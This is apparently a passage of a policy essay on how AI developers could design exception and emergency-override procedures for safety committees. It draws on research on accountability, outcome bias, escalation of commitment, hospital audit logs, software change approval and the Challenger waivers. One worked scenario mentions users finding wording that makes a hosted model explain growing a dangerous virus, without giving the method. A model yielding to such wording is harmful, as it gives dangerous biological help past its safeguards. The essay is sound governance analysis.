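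The ethics boards are the strongest reason to think that an internal committee can still work. Many of them are part of the hospital whose research they review, and the hospital may badly want it to go ahead. But federal rules require at least one member with no other connection to the institution, and members can't vote on projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The hospital's managers can't approve research the board has rejected, and the FDA can inspect the board and disqualify it. A company could adopt the rules on membership, voting and rejected projects by itself, but it couldn't supply the outside authority, and without one it could repeal those rules when they became inconvenient.

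The NRC licenses senior reactor operators personally, so an operator who approves a reckless departure from the rules can lose the right to do the job at any plant. A duty officer at an AI company has no such licence to lose and mainly risks discipline from the employer, which may well be pleased that the model was released on time.

California's SB 53 provides some outside supervision. If a large developer's framework required the committee to confirm an emergency release within seven days, the developer could face a penalty for ignoring the deadline. But the attorney general, unlike a surveillance judge, can't rule on the release during those seven days.

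An outside authority doesn't guarantee an effective check either. The surveillance court formally refused none of the government's requests for electronic surveillance in 2012, and Ireland took more than a decade to act on Derrybrien. An internal committee with a record of refusing requests might be a better check than an outside body that always agrees. But outsiders would have to see that record to believe it, and AI companies don't publish one.

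The exceptions in other fields also cover smaller acts than an AI release, such as treating one patient in an emergency, placing one target under emergency surveillance, or departing from the licence at one nuclear plant. A model can reach millions of people on its first day, so five working days could be a very long time to wait before telling the committee. The nuclear deadline of an hour is a better starting point for a widely available model, but even an hour would be too late for published weights.

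## Experiments and field studies on the timing of review

Later review protects people only if reviewers are willing to refuse, and the worked comparison depended heavily on how often they refuse. Laboratory experiments can't measure that rate at an AI company, because most put students in made-up situations with nothing at stake, but they can show what makes reviewers more likely to approve. The field evidence comes from hospitals, software teams and NASA, although nobody controlled the conditions there.

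### Justifying a decision before and after making it

People might think harder about a decision if they know they will have to justify it. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested whether this depends on when people do their thinking. Their 325 participants gave opinions on four disputed policies, such as capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. The researchers promised some participants anonymity and told the rest they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. They told some of these participants that the other person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and the others nothing about the person's views.

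Half the participants wrote their thoughts on each policy before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first. Two coders then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1, someone who saw considerations on both sides 3, and someone who also explained how those considerations fit together 5.

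| Who would hear the justification | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face someone with unknown views made people's thinking more complex if they hadn't yet taken a position, but if they had, it made their thinking simpler and they concentrated on reasons why they were right. Taking a position didn't have this effect by itself, since the anonymous participants scored about the same whether or not they had taken one.

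This suggests that a product team will look harder for weaknesses in a model if it has to justify the release before choosing a date than if it has to defend the release afterwards. But requiring approval before release may not be enough. By 28 May, the company in the example has announced its launch and paid for the advertisements, so the team is committed before the committee has decided.

The differences were small for a seven-point scale, and people who think in more complex ways don't necessarily make better decisions. Everyone who had to justify an opinion knew so before taking a position, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people learn of a review only afterwards. In an earlier experiment by Philip Tetlock, about a murder trial, participants who expected to justify their judgement paid more attention to all the evidence and relied less on first impressions. According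 to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of his work, this was true only if they knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. By the same logic, a company gains little by announcing a review after the team has run its tests and interpreted the results.

Participants who knew the other person's politics coped more easily, by moving their opinions towards that person's. On a seven-point scale from conservative to liberal, those who expected to talk to a liberal averaged 5.49 and those who expected a conservative averaged 4.37. This happened only if they wrote down their thoughts before taking a position. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock compared some of these shifts to an elastic band, because people snap back to their old view when the audience disappears. Similarly, a team that knows its CEO wants an early launch might write the safeguards report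 the CEO hopes to read. If a cautious committee has to approve the release, the team might promise close monitoring and then neglect it after approval.

*Do the Right Thing* found something similar among professionals. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

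Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must also expect questions from an audience that is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reached their view. Finally, they must not know the audience's own views. An AI company could meet most of these conditions, but the last is difficult when the reviewers are colleagues whose opinions everyone knows.

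In less favourable conditions, review can make decisions worse. A chapter from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists studies in which accountability made people more defensive, more distracted by weak evidence and more willing to keep putting resources into a failing project. A company therefore can't assume that an extra review at any stage will be harmless.

### Judging a decision by its result

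On 22 June, the committee will know how three weeks of use turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested in five experiments whether people judge a decision by its result even when the result is not evidence of how good the decision was.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain kept a 55-year-old man from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and extend his life, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated his doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.7 points.

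Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, but they had still rated the successful decisions more highly. Telling a safety committee to ignore what happened after the release may therefore not work.

One possible explanation is that the students didn't believe they had been told everything the doctor knew. To test this, Baron and Hershey asked 40 other students to rate choices between simple gambles for money, where the chances were plain and there was nothing more to know. The students still rated a choice more highly if the chosen gamble won, or if the rejected option would have lost. The same bias could affect refusals at an AI company. If a committee blocks a release and a competitor then launches a similar model without trouble, the committee will look too cautious, even if its refusal was sensible on the evidence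 it had.

In the final experiment, 111 students said whether they would let another student choose gambles for both of them. In one version, the other student first bet on drawing a red card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to an ordinary deck for the second bet. Switching made more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card suggested that the unknown deck was a poor one. But participants put more trust in the student who switched after a win. Of the 29 who heard of two wins, 13 became more willing to let the student decide, while 12 of the 29 who heard of two losses became less willing.

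These were small experiments, but the main result has held up in a much larger one. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online after publishing their analysis plan. Each person saw only one result, as a real reviewer would. The average rating for the doctor's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most participants thought they should take the result into account, but even the 44 who thought they shouldn't gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

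The replication covered only one medical scenario, and its participants were not experts. Professional reviewers may be less biased, and Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that seniority weakens the effect. But experience in a job clearly doesn't make people immune. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a study in which basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one that gave them very little information.

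Neither study included a group that didn't know the result, so the gap between the ratings could mean that success makes people too lenient, that failure makes them too harsh, or both. Most early releases will probably cause no visible disaster, so a committee that reviews them late will usually be judging an apparent success. If the effect is mostly harshness after failure, late review would be less lax after three uneventful weeks than the ratings suggest, but unfair to a manager who took a reasonable risk and was unlucky.

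Success also made people somewhat more likely to think that others would have made the same decision, with average ratings on a five-point scale of 4.04 after success and 3.78 after failure. This small difference could help an exception become normal practice, because a release that went well looks like something any sensible manager would have done.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a reasonable sign of a bad decision if the decision-maker knew more than the reviewer. If users got around the biology filter on the first day, the committee should ask what the team knew about its weaknesses. Three weeks without trouble would be much weaker evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. For the June release, this would require a record of what the team knew on 1 June, written before anyone could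 see how the launch went.

### Reversing one's own decision

Some members of the committee may have supported the early release themselves. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether people find it harder to give up on a failing choice if they made it themselves. In the experiment, 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research, while others took over after someone else had chosen. All of them then learned whether the funded division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two.

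Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million. Staw called this escalating commitment, and thought the students were trying to justify their first decision by making it succeed.

*Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) reports a role-play with 183 people, some working alone and some in groups. Both individuals and groups put more money into a failing choice if they had made it themselves. Sending a review to a committee therefore wouldn't solve this problem if the same committee had approved the release.

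Later attempts to repeat Staw's result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists that failure and another attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a set of preregistered studies, found partial support for Staw.

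Escalation is therefore less certain than outcome bias, and Staw's figures shouldn't be used to predict how often an AI company would withdraw a model. The students in his experiment had no reputation or salary at stake, which may have made it easier for them to change their minds than for a real manager. But a manager who learned that a model was dangerous would have a strong reason to stop, which the students lacked because nobody could be hurt if they continued.

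Companies might also be able to reduce the tendency. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several methods and found that three worked best: making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting a minimum target in advance and changing course if the project missed it, and judging people on how they made the decision instead of on its result. In the June example, the company could promise on 1 June to suspend the model if the filter let through more than 2% of dangerous test requests, so that the committee would have a standard set before the first sales figures arrived.

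The evidence for these methods is also weaker than it first appeared. Another FORRT entry, *Deescalation strategies*, lists one attempt to replicate the findings on judging the process or the result. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could and didn't find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability, and FORRT records the replication as a failure. Separate research on failing new products found little benefit from stopping rules that managers chose themselves, partly because the managers interpreted information to make the product look more successful than it was. A target of 2% would be easier to enforce if someone outside the product team set it and ran the tests.

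A simpler remedy is to have a different person make the second decision. In Staw's experiment, students who took over after someone else had chosen a failing division gave it less new money than those who had chosen it themselves. Replications have been mixed, so the benefit is uncertain, but the change still seems worth making in an AI company because it takes little effort and also reduces conflicts of interest. For example, a duty officer who approves an emergency release could give evidence, but not vote, when the full committee reviews the decision a week later.

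Judging managers on their process also has a drawback. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) found that people who had to account for their process tended to follow rules too closely, while those who had to account for their results tended to stray too far from them. An AI company would probably prefer too much rule-following before a launch, but the same tendency could lead an engineer to wait for a signature while someone is attacking a live model.

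### When overriding becomes routine

Hospitals have tested a form of later review on a large scale. Many let staff open a patient's record without normal permission if they give a reason, which someone can check later. They allow this because a doctor treating an unconscious stranger can't wait for an administrator. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined how staff used such an override in Norway in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006).

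In one month, 43% of the system's users overrode the normal limits, for 54% of the patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the override too often for it to count as an exception. The log had nearly 300,000 entries for the month. Spending one minute on each would take an auditor about 5,000 hours, or a month's work for around 30 people. Many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or too vague to help, so even a careful auditor would have struggled to tell proper use from snooping.

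The study doesn't show that most of these uses were improper. Doctors and nurses often move between wards and help with each other's patients, and the normal permissions may have been too narrow for the way they worked. Røstad and Edsberg treated the log partly as evidence of what the rules should have allowed. The US military handbook gives similar advice about repeated requests for the same deviation. But when legitimate overrides are so common, improper ones are harder to find in the log.

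An AI developer releases far fewer models than a hospital opens records, so its committee could easily read every request for an early launch. The hospital's problem of having too many overrides to review is more likely to arise in everyday decisions, such as small updates to a filter or engineers' use of an internal model. If staff could override a limit on internal use by choosing "urgent research" from a menu, the company might soon have thousands of overrides and no practical way to review the reasons for them. It could still count the overrides, and a sudden rise would be a useful warning even if nobody read the reasons.

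The Norwegian log can't show whether prior approval would have been better, because the study didn't measure its possible effects. Making staff wait for permission might have protected privacy but delayed treatment. The log does show that promised reviews can fail to happen in any meaningful way, even if no one cancels them.

### Outside approval of software changes

Many software companies require a manager or committee to approve each product change before it reaches customers. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim examined whether this works, using four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. They asked how teams approved changes, and compared the answers with how quickly teams delivered software, how often changes caused failures, and how long it took to restore service afterwards.

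Teams that needed approval from someone outside the team delivered changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. Forsgren and her co-authors concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process. They recommended that team members review each other's changes and use automatic tests to catch bad ones.

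The finding is not strong evidence against prior approval, because a colleague's review also takes place before the change goes live. It is mainly about who approves a change, and it suggests that a distant committee adds delay without catching much that the team has missed. This fits Shavell's point that the people who run an activity often know its risks best.

People reported the figures for their own teams, and researchers didn't assign teams to different approval processes. A bank with old, fragile software may both need more approvals and release changes more slowly, in which case the approvals wouldn't be causing the delay. Those banks might also have had more failures without approvals, so similar failure rates could mean that the approvals prevented some.

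Another difficulty is that most of these changes are reversible. If an update breaks a shopping website, the team can restore the old version within hours, and the main cost is lost sales. The surveys counted failures of this kind and were not designed to detect rare catastrophes. A committee that prevented one disaster in ten thousand changes would barely lower the average failure rate.

The results therefore apply best to routine updates of hosted AI models, such as fixing a filter that wrongly refuses harmless questions. They apply much less to the June release, which the company could only partly undo, and hardly at all to publishing weights. Forsgren and her co-authors also asked about teams that needed outside approval only for high-risk changes, and found no link between that rule and delivery performance. This suggests that a developer could reserve its committee for dangerous decisions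 without slowing everything else.

### The waivers before the Challenger accident

Prior approval can become routine too. In 1986, the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA had waived the same launch constraint six times in a row before the accident.

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. After a flight in April 1985, engineers discovered that gas had burned past one of these seals and damaged its backup. That July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, which barred the shuttle from flying until someone either solved the problem or waived the constraint. Mulloy then waived it for each of the next six flights, all of which landed safely. On 28 January 1986, the seals in a different booster joint failed during Challenger's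 launch, and all seven crew members died.

A NASA manager had authority to waive a written launch constraint, and he issued the waivers before the flights. That timing was stricter than anything Anthropic requires for a change between Risk Reports. But the same manager had imposed the constraint, so no one with a fresh view had to approve the waivers. The Rogers Commission also found that NASA had no system to make all levels of management consider launch constraints and their waivers. Officials at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, testified that they hadn't known about the constraint. There was no record of a waiver for Challenger's last flight.

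In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers gradually came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster seals. They had expected no damage. When they found some, they analysed it, decided that the remaining safety margin was acceptable, and treated that amount of damage as normal. Later damage then seemed less alarming because they compared it with the new normal instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

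The Commission criticised poor communication and managers who gave in to pressure. It found that on the night before the launch, Thiokol's managers had overruled their own engineers, who feared that the cold would stiffen the seals. Vaughan put more weight on the years before that night. She argued that most people involved were following NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable. If she is right, replacing a few reckless managers wouldn't have been enough to prevent the accident, because careful people had approved most of the steps that led to it.

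The successful flights made each new waiver easier to defend, but they were weak evidence of safety. Suppose a flight with the faulty seals had a 5% chance of disaster. Six safe flights in a row would still be likely, with a probability of about 74% (0.95⁶), even though the risk was unacceptable. If the chance of disaster were 10%, the probability would still be more than half. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot doesn't make the next one safer.

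Everyone who studies the six waivers knows that an accident followed, so outcome bias affects them too. Without the accident, the same waivers might have looked like sensible engineering judgement. NASA also approved many other waivers that were not followed by disaster, so one case can't show how often waivers become dangerous. It does show that a series of formal approvals, each given in advance, can let a known fault continue until it kills people.

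An AI company could repeat the pattern with early releases. Suppose the committee approves the June release with an unfinished filter test, and nothing bad happens. The next team will request the same exception and cite June as proof that it is safe. By the fourth request, the committee may be comparing the new model with the last exception instead of the policy. The company would also have less evidence than NASA did. NASA recovered the boosters after each flight, so engineers could see the burned seals, but a developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack.

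Those inspections were a kind of later review, and they gave NASA repeated warnings. The engineers looked at the damage, explained it and cleared the shuttle to fly again. NASA therefore used both prior approval and later review for the same fault, but the people who examined the evidence after one flight mostly belonged to the organisation that wanted the next one to go ahead.

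## How an exception process can be built

Anthropic, OpenAI and their main competitors have no general procedure for exceptions, but companies that run large computer systems have needed one for years. Their engineers sometimes have to repair a failing system at night, before the usual reviewers can check the repair. The rules these companies developed suit a hosted AI model fairly well, since it is also software that a company can change within minutes. The rules are much less useful for published weights, which a company can't recall.

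Suppose the company in the June example writes an exception procedure. Its safety committee remains the full authority, and a duty officer from the safety team is on call at all hours.

### Which reasons count

The company first has to decide which reasons justify acting before the committee has ruled. A good rule would let staff act first only when waiting would expose people to harm that the departure would reduce, because a reason like "urgent business need" would cover almost any launch. They should also have to point to something others can check, such as an alert from the monitoring system. Teams could cite a competitor's launch or an expiring contract only when asking for approval beforehand.

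IT departments set similar limits. The British Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* covers emergencies in which engineers may have to bypass normal processes to restore a service. Ideally, teams have their own fail-safes and use this process only as a last resort.

A short list of reasons will eventually leave out a real emergency that nobody predicted. The company can lessen this problem by ensuring a few committee members can meet by phone within hours, and by adding a reason to the list once a case shows it is needed.

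### Risk and reversibility

The next step is to sort requests by whether the departure raises or lowers risk, and by whether the company could withdraw it.

| | The company could withdraw it within a day | The company could not withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers risk | The duty officer approves, and the committee reviews within 72 hours. Example: a stricter filter | Three committee members approve by phone beforehand. Example: a public warning that reveals a weakness |
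| Raises risk | The full committee approves beforehand. Example: hosting a model before its tests are complete | The committee and the board both approve beforehand. Example: publishing that model's weights |

A team requesting an exception should have to say how long withdrawing its system would take. The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), the company's internal rules for building AI systems, required teams to document a plan for rolling back the system and how long the rollback might take to reach every place where the system ran. If a team can't give a figure, the committee should treat the exception as irreversible.

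It can also be hard to tell whether a change lowers risk. A rushed repair to the biology filter might disable another check, or stop a doctor from getting an answer about an infection. The duty officer should use the emergency route only for changes that leave every other protection in place, and record who might lose access to something useful.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has a working system for sorting changes. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* (2025) reports that providers used to give 30 days' notice and request approval before a significant change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) mostly replaces approval with notice. Providers don't announce routine changes. They report moderate ones within 10 business days of finishing them, and announce the largest ones twice,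 30 and 10 business days in advance.

Among the examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is a moderate change if it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. Adding an AI feature that trains on their data is one of the largest changes.

FedRAMP defends its switch from approval to notice on the ground that no single agency should block improvements to a service that others may use. That is reasonable for cloud services, because an agency that dislikes a planned change has time to respond. But the people most at risk from an early AI release may not be customers, and a notice to customers does not protect them. FedRAMP's sorting of changes is therefore more useful to an AI developer than its switch to notice.

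Somebody also has to do the sorting, and a team in a hurry will prefer the lenient category. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes asking employees a few factual questions and automatically assigning requirements based on their answers, with quality checks on the results. The company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day, which is too many for one senior committee. Automatic sorting will make some mistakes, so someone outside the product teams should regularly check a sample, including changes classified as needing no review.

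### Who may approve and who must know

The duty officer shouldn't approve an emergency departure alone. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, explains how Google uses a second person's approval to catch mistakes and discourage abuse. It also warns that social pressure can lead to bad approvals, for example when an engineer doesn't feel able to reject a request from a manager or from someone standing over their desk, and that "the system is of little value" if people can't refuse. It suggests letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit some or all approvals.

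The person requesting an exception, and anyone whose bonus or targets depend on the launch date, shouldn't help decide whether to grant the exception. The duty officer shouldn't vote when the committee reviews an emergency decision. These rules can't remove every conflict of interest, because all employees who own shares benefit when the company does well. The rules also make the night rota harder to fill, so the company would need to train and pay more people.

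For longer exceptions, a named senior person should accept the risk. US federal agencies already do this for their computer systems under the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) from NIST, the US standards agency. According to a short NIST guide (2021), a senior management official must determine whether the risk of operating a system is acceptable. In an emergency, the duty officer would accept the risk only until the committee's deadline.

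The committee should hear about an emergency departure from policy as it happens. If the duty officer has to send an email afterwards, the message may arrive late or not at all. The company can avoid this by having the override software automatically alert every committee member whenever someone uses it to bypass the normal review.

The alert will be more informative if the override does only one thing. Barrett and colleagues point out that when an engineer opens a general administrator session, the log entry doesn't record what the engineer did next. A tool that can only tighten the biology filter leaves a much clearer record, but the company must build and test it before the emergency. Frequent alerts would train members to ignore them, which is another reason to keep routine changes out of the emergency route.

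### The deadline and what follows it

FedRAMP lets providers make even the largest changes during an emergency without advance notice. Afterward, they must notify everyone concerned, supply the usual documents and complete an assessment. The emergency clause sets no deadline for these steps, so a busy provider could put them off for months.

The company should set a fixed review deadline that starts when the officer acts, because the committee could postpone one that starts when it opens the file. For a hosted model, 72 hours gives engineers time to collect evidence and committee members time to read it. A shorter deadline would limit exposure but make reviews more hurried, while a longer one would lead to the gradual extensions that have been a problem in surveillance law.

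If the deadline passes without a decision, the permission should lapse, so that a delay doesn't count as approval. For an early release, this means the company withdraws the model. Undoing an urgent repair to a filter would reopen the hole, so the company should instead switch off the affected feature, such as answers about viruses, until someone has reviewed the repair. Some users will lose a useful feature because the committee was slow, but their complaints may make the committee meet sooner next time.

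### The record and the review

FedRAMP's notices are a useful model for the written record. They include the type of change and why the provider classified it that way, the reason for the change, its effect on customers, a plan for checking the change, an analysis of its impact, and the approver's name and title. Providers must keep twelve months of notices available in a form that people and software can read.

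The company should also record what the team knew when it acted, which tests were missing and how likely the team thought serious harm was. In an overnight emergency, a few lines are enough before the officer acts, and the team can complete the rest within 24 hours. Google links entries in its access logs to an identifier such as a ticket or customer case number, so software can check whether the stated reason matches a real case. This works better than a free-text box, which people tend to fill with words like "urgent".

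The record should also show how the team will close the gap. Microsoft's 2022 standard had no general exception clause, but its rules on human oversight and on helping people understand a system's output contained something close to one. If a system missed its release criteria, the team had to consult the reviewers named in the impact assessment and write a plan for managing the gap until the team could close it. For sensitive uses, the team also had to consult Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. These rules did not require the reviewers' consent, and they set no end date. Microsoft has since rewritten the standard.

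When the committee reviews an emergency departure, it has to decide whether the officer acted reasonably and whether the departure should continue. It should judge the officer only on what they knew or could have found out in the time available. Otherwise, a lucky result would excuse a careless decision. Telling reviewers to ignore a result doesn't work well, so members could read the original record and write down their judgement before learning what happened next. They should then use all the new evidence to decide whether to continue the departure.

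Keeping the result from reviewers is hard when everyone in the company already knows it, and impossible after a public disaster. The company could ask an outsider to judge those cases, but finding someone with the necessary knowledge and clearance may take longer than 72 hours.

### Expiry and unfinished work

An exception the committee approves should also have an end date. US agencies commonly put one on a system's "authorisation to operate", the formal permission described in NIST's framework. An agency can grant this permission to a system with known weaknesses, as long as the agency keeps a list of them and a plan for fixing each one.

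CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes the steps in its handbook for these lists. Staff identify a weakness, plan the correction, find the money, set a completion date, do the work and verify that it succeeded. They can also accept the risk "when applicable", which could become an easy way to clear the list without fixing anything. An AI company should therefore require the same senior approval to accept a weakness permanently as for the original exception.

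Expiry dates create work, and a committee that renews dozens of exceptions every month will soon stop reading them. It could require a more senior person to approve each renewal, so that renewing an exception is harder than fixing the problem that made it necessary. Emergency access should end much sooner. Oracle's A-Team recommends getting fast approval from the board that reviews IT changes, then removing the special access as soon as the emergency ends.

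### Limits on repeated use

Software companies can stop releases when a service fails too often. They set a reliability target and treat the failures it permits as an "error budget". *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If errors exceed the budget, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most serious problems until the service meets its target again.

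*Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) adds an exception to release freezes for when a company badly needs to release something, for instance before a conference. Product managers get a "silver bullet", a very limited right to override the freeze. Using it has to have a serious downside, and the company treats each use as a failure and investigates how to avoid another.

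An AI company should limit the number of exceptions rather than the number of harms, because no annual number of biological attacks is acceptable. It could allow each product group to request one early release in any twelve-month period, with a written investigation after each one the committee approves. A second request in that period would need the board's approval as well as the committee's. The twelve months should run from each use of the exception. If the limit reset every January, a group could make one early release in December and another a few weeks later. Hilton and colleagues give a similar reason for recommending rolling periods for error budgets.

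A limit on exceptions can also create risks. Hilton and colleagues report that when developers keep adding changes during a freeze, the backlog causes a burst of failures once releases resume. A product team that has used its one exception might likewise put several untested features into its next launch, so the committee should review large launches more closely after a refusal. The limit should never apply to urgent safety repairs, because a team might leave a dangerous fault in place to save its exception.

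Teams that misuse the emergency route should lose it for a while. FedRAMP can require a provider under a formal corrective plan to get approval before making significant changes, while other providers only give notice.

### Publication and changes to the rule

The company should publish each exception within 30 days, with the rule, the reason, the approver's position and the outcome. If the details would help an attacker, it can immediately publish that it made an exception and publish the details after fixing the weakness. It should publish refusals too. Journalists and competitors may use the list against the company, which is probably why few companies would volunteer to publish it.

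After three exceptions to the same rule in a year, the committee should have to decide whether the rule or the company's process needs to change. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise that if engineers keep needing emergency access for the same task, the company should usually build a safer, normal way to do that task. Sometimes the change will need to make requirements stricter. For example, if three teams ran out of time for the same test, the company could require teams to start it earlier.

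Any amendment should apply only to requests that arrive after it takes effect. This prevents a team from changing a rule in the week of its own launch. A team with a good case must still ask for an exception to a rule everyone agrees is wrong, but that requires only one more meeting.

### Two requests

Reliability engineers at Google Cloud tested one of their policies by running invented scenarios through it to find the difficult cases. The exception procedure can be tested the same way.

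At 02:10 on 14 July, the company's monitoring system shows that users have found wording that gets a hosted model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The policy requires two working days of review before anyone changes a live filter. An engineer has written a filter rule that blocks the wording, and could remove the rule in ten minutes.

At 09:00 on 8 September, the product team asks to release a new hosted model on 11 September because a competitor launched one on 7 September. The company had planned to release its model on 28 September, after the last tests of the biology filter finish on 25 September.

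| Step | Filter repair | Early release |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Users are getting dangerous answers | A competitor has launched |
| Sorting | Lowers risk; removable in ten minutes | Raises risk; the company could withdraw the model within a day |
| First decision | 14 July, 02:35: the duty officer and a security engineer approve | 8 September, 09:20: the duty officer rejects the emergency route |
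| Notice to the committee | 02:40, as the repair goes live | 09:20, with the request |
| Full record due | 15 July, 02:40 | 9 September, 17:00 |
| Committee's deadline | 17 July, 02:40 | 15 September, 17:00 |
| If the committee does nothing | The model stops answering questions about viruses | The early release does not happen |
| Committee's decision | 16 July, 10:00: confirms the repair until 28 July | 10 September, 14:00: refuses the release but allows a small trial |

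In July, the committee reads the record from 02:35 and agrees that the officer acted sensibly. It then finds in the logs that the new rule blocks the dangerous wording but also 3% of ordinary biology questions. It lets the rule stay for two weeks while engineers prepare a more precise version and put it through the normal review.

In September, the head of product presents the request and leaves the room. The committee asks whether waiting would produce the missing evidence and learns that it would take 15 days. It therefore refuses the general release but lets 200 customers vetted by the company use the model from 14 to 28 September, with all biology questions blocked. The trial counts as the product group's one exception for the year.

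The committee could review the July repair afterwards because a two-day wait would have left the dangerous answers available. If the repair had been a mistake, some students would have received unnecessary refusals for a few days, and the problem would soon have shown up in the logs. Launching the new model on 11 September, however, would not protect anyone. Waiting would cost the company 17 days of sales but provide the test results.

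The competitor's launch could still affect the level of risk. If its model already gives the same dangerous help to anyone who asks, the company's model might add little risk. But someone has to test that claim, and the product team shouldn't judge it. The committee can consider the evidence before the release and change its decision if the argument is good.

### When one fact changes

If the company had published the weights of the model with the faulty filter, the duty officer could still repair the version on the company's own servers at 02:40, but the repair wouldn't reach copies that other people were running. The company could offer those people a corrected version and warn them about the weakness. However, attackers could learn what to try from a detailed warning, and the company couldn't take it back. Three committee members would therefore have to approve the warning by phone before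 it went out, although the duty officer could make the repair without them.

Publishing weights would change the September request even more. A trial from 14 to 28 September would be impossible, because copies of the weights would keep working after the end date. The committee and the board would have to decide before publication and treat the decision as permanent. With the final tests only two weeks away, it is hard to think of a business reason that would justify approval.

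Suppose the weights are private again, but too few committee members are available to decide. The July repair still goes live on time. If nobody can review it by 02:40 on 17 July, the model stops answering questions about viruses, which is inconvenient but safe. In September, the deadline passes and the company doesn't release the model early. The product team can't take the request back to the duty officer, because a business reason still isn't an emergency when the committee is unavailable.

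The company should appoint deputies in advance for the people who approve exceptions, under the same conflict-of-interest rules, so that one person's illness doesn't shut down a feature or delay a launch. It should also set the order in which deputies serve, or a product team could wait until an approver is on holiday and choose the deputy most likely to agree. No deputy should decide in the board's place whether to publish model weights, since a delay is easier to fix than a mistaken publication.

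### Whether to have an exception route at all

Some people will object that any exception route encourages people to seek exceptions. A manager who might otherwise wait for the tests to finish will probably request an exception if there is a form for it. The Norwegian hospitals' experience with emergency access supports this worry. Barrett and colleagues also warn that without a strong culture of checking, audits can become "rubber stamps" and emergency access can become routine.

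Supporters of an exception process usually reply that people will break the rules anyway, and that without such a process they will leave no record. An engineer who sees dangerous answers at 02:10 is unlikely to wait two days for approval just because the policy has no emergency clause. The engineer will more likely use a colleague's password or describe the repair as routine, and the committee may never learn of it. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem with testing, where staff who aren't given a good place to run tests will run them on the live system and get around the controls.

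This reply is convincing for emergencies but less so for launches. A public release takes many people and weeks of preparation, so a product team can't easily carry one out in secret. A company could reasonably refuse all exceptions for publishing the weights of an untested model, with little risk that teams would do it secretly instead. But a research team can start using a model internally without anyone outside the team noticing, so a strict ban on internal deployment may mostly reduce the number of departures from the policy that people admit to.

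A company can partly test which side is right. Each month, someone outside the product teams could compare the list of exceptions with the technical logs and look for changes that had neither a normal review nor an exception. If there are many such changes, staff are avoiding the exception route, perhaps because it is too slow. If there are few but exceptions keep rising, the route may have become too easy. A rise in the first year would be hard to interpret, because some of the new exceptions would be departures from policy that staff used to make without telling anyone.
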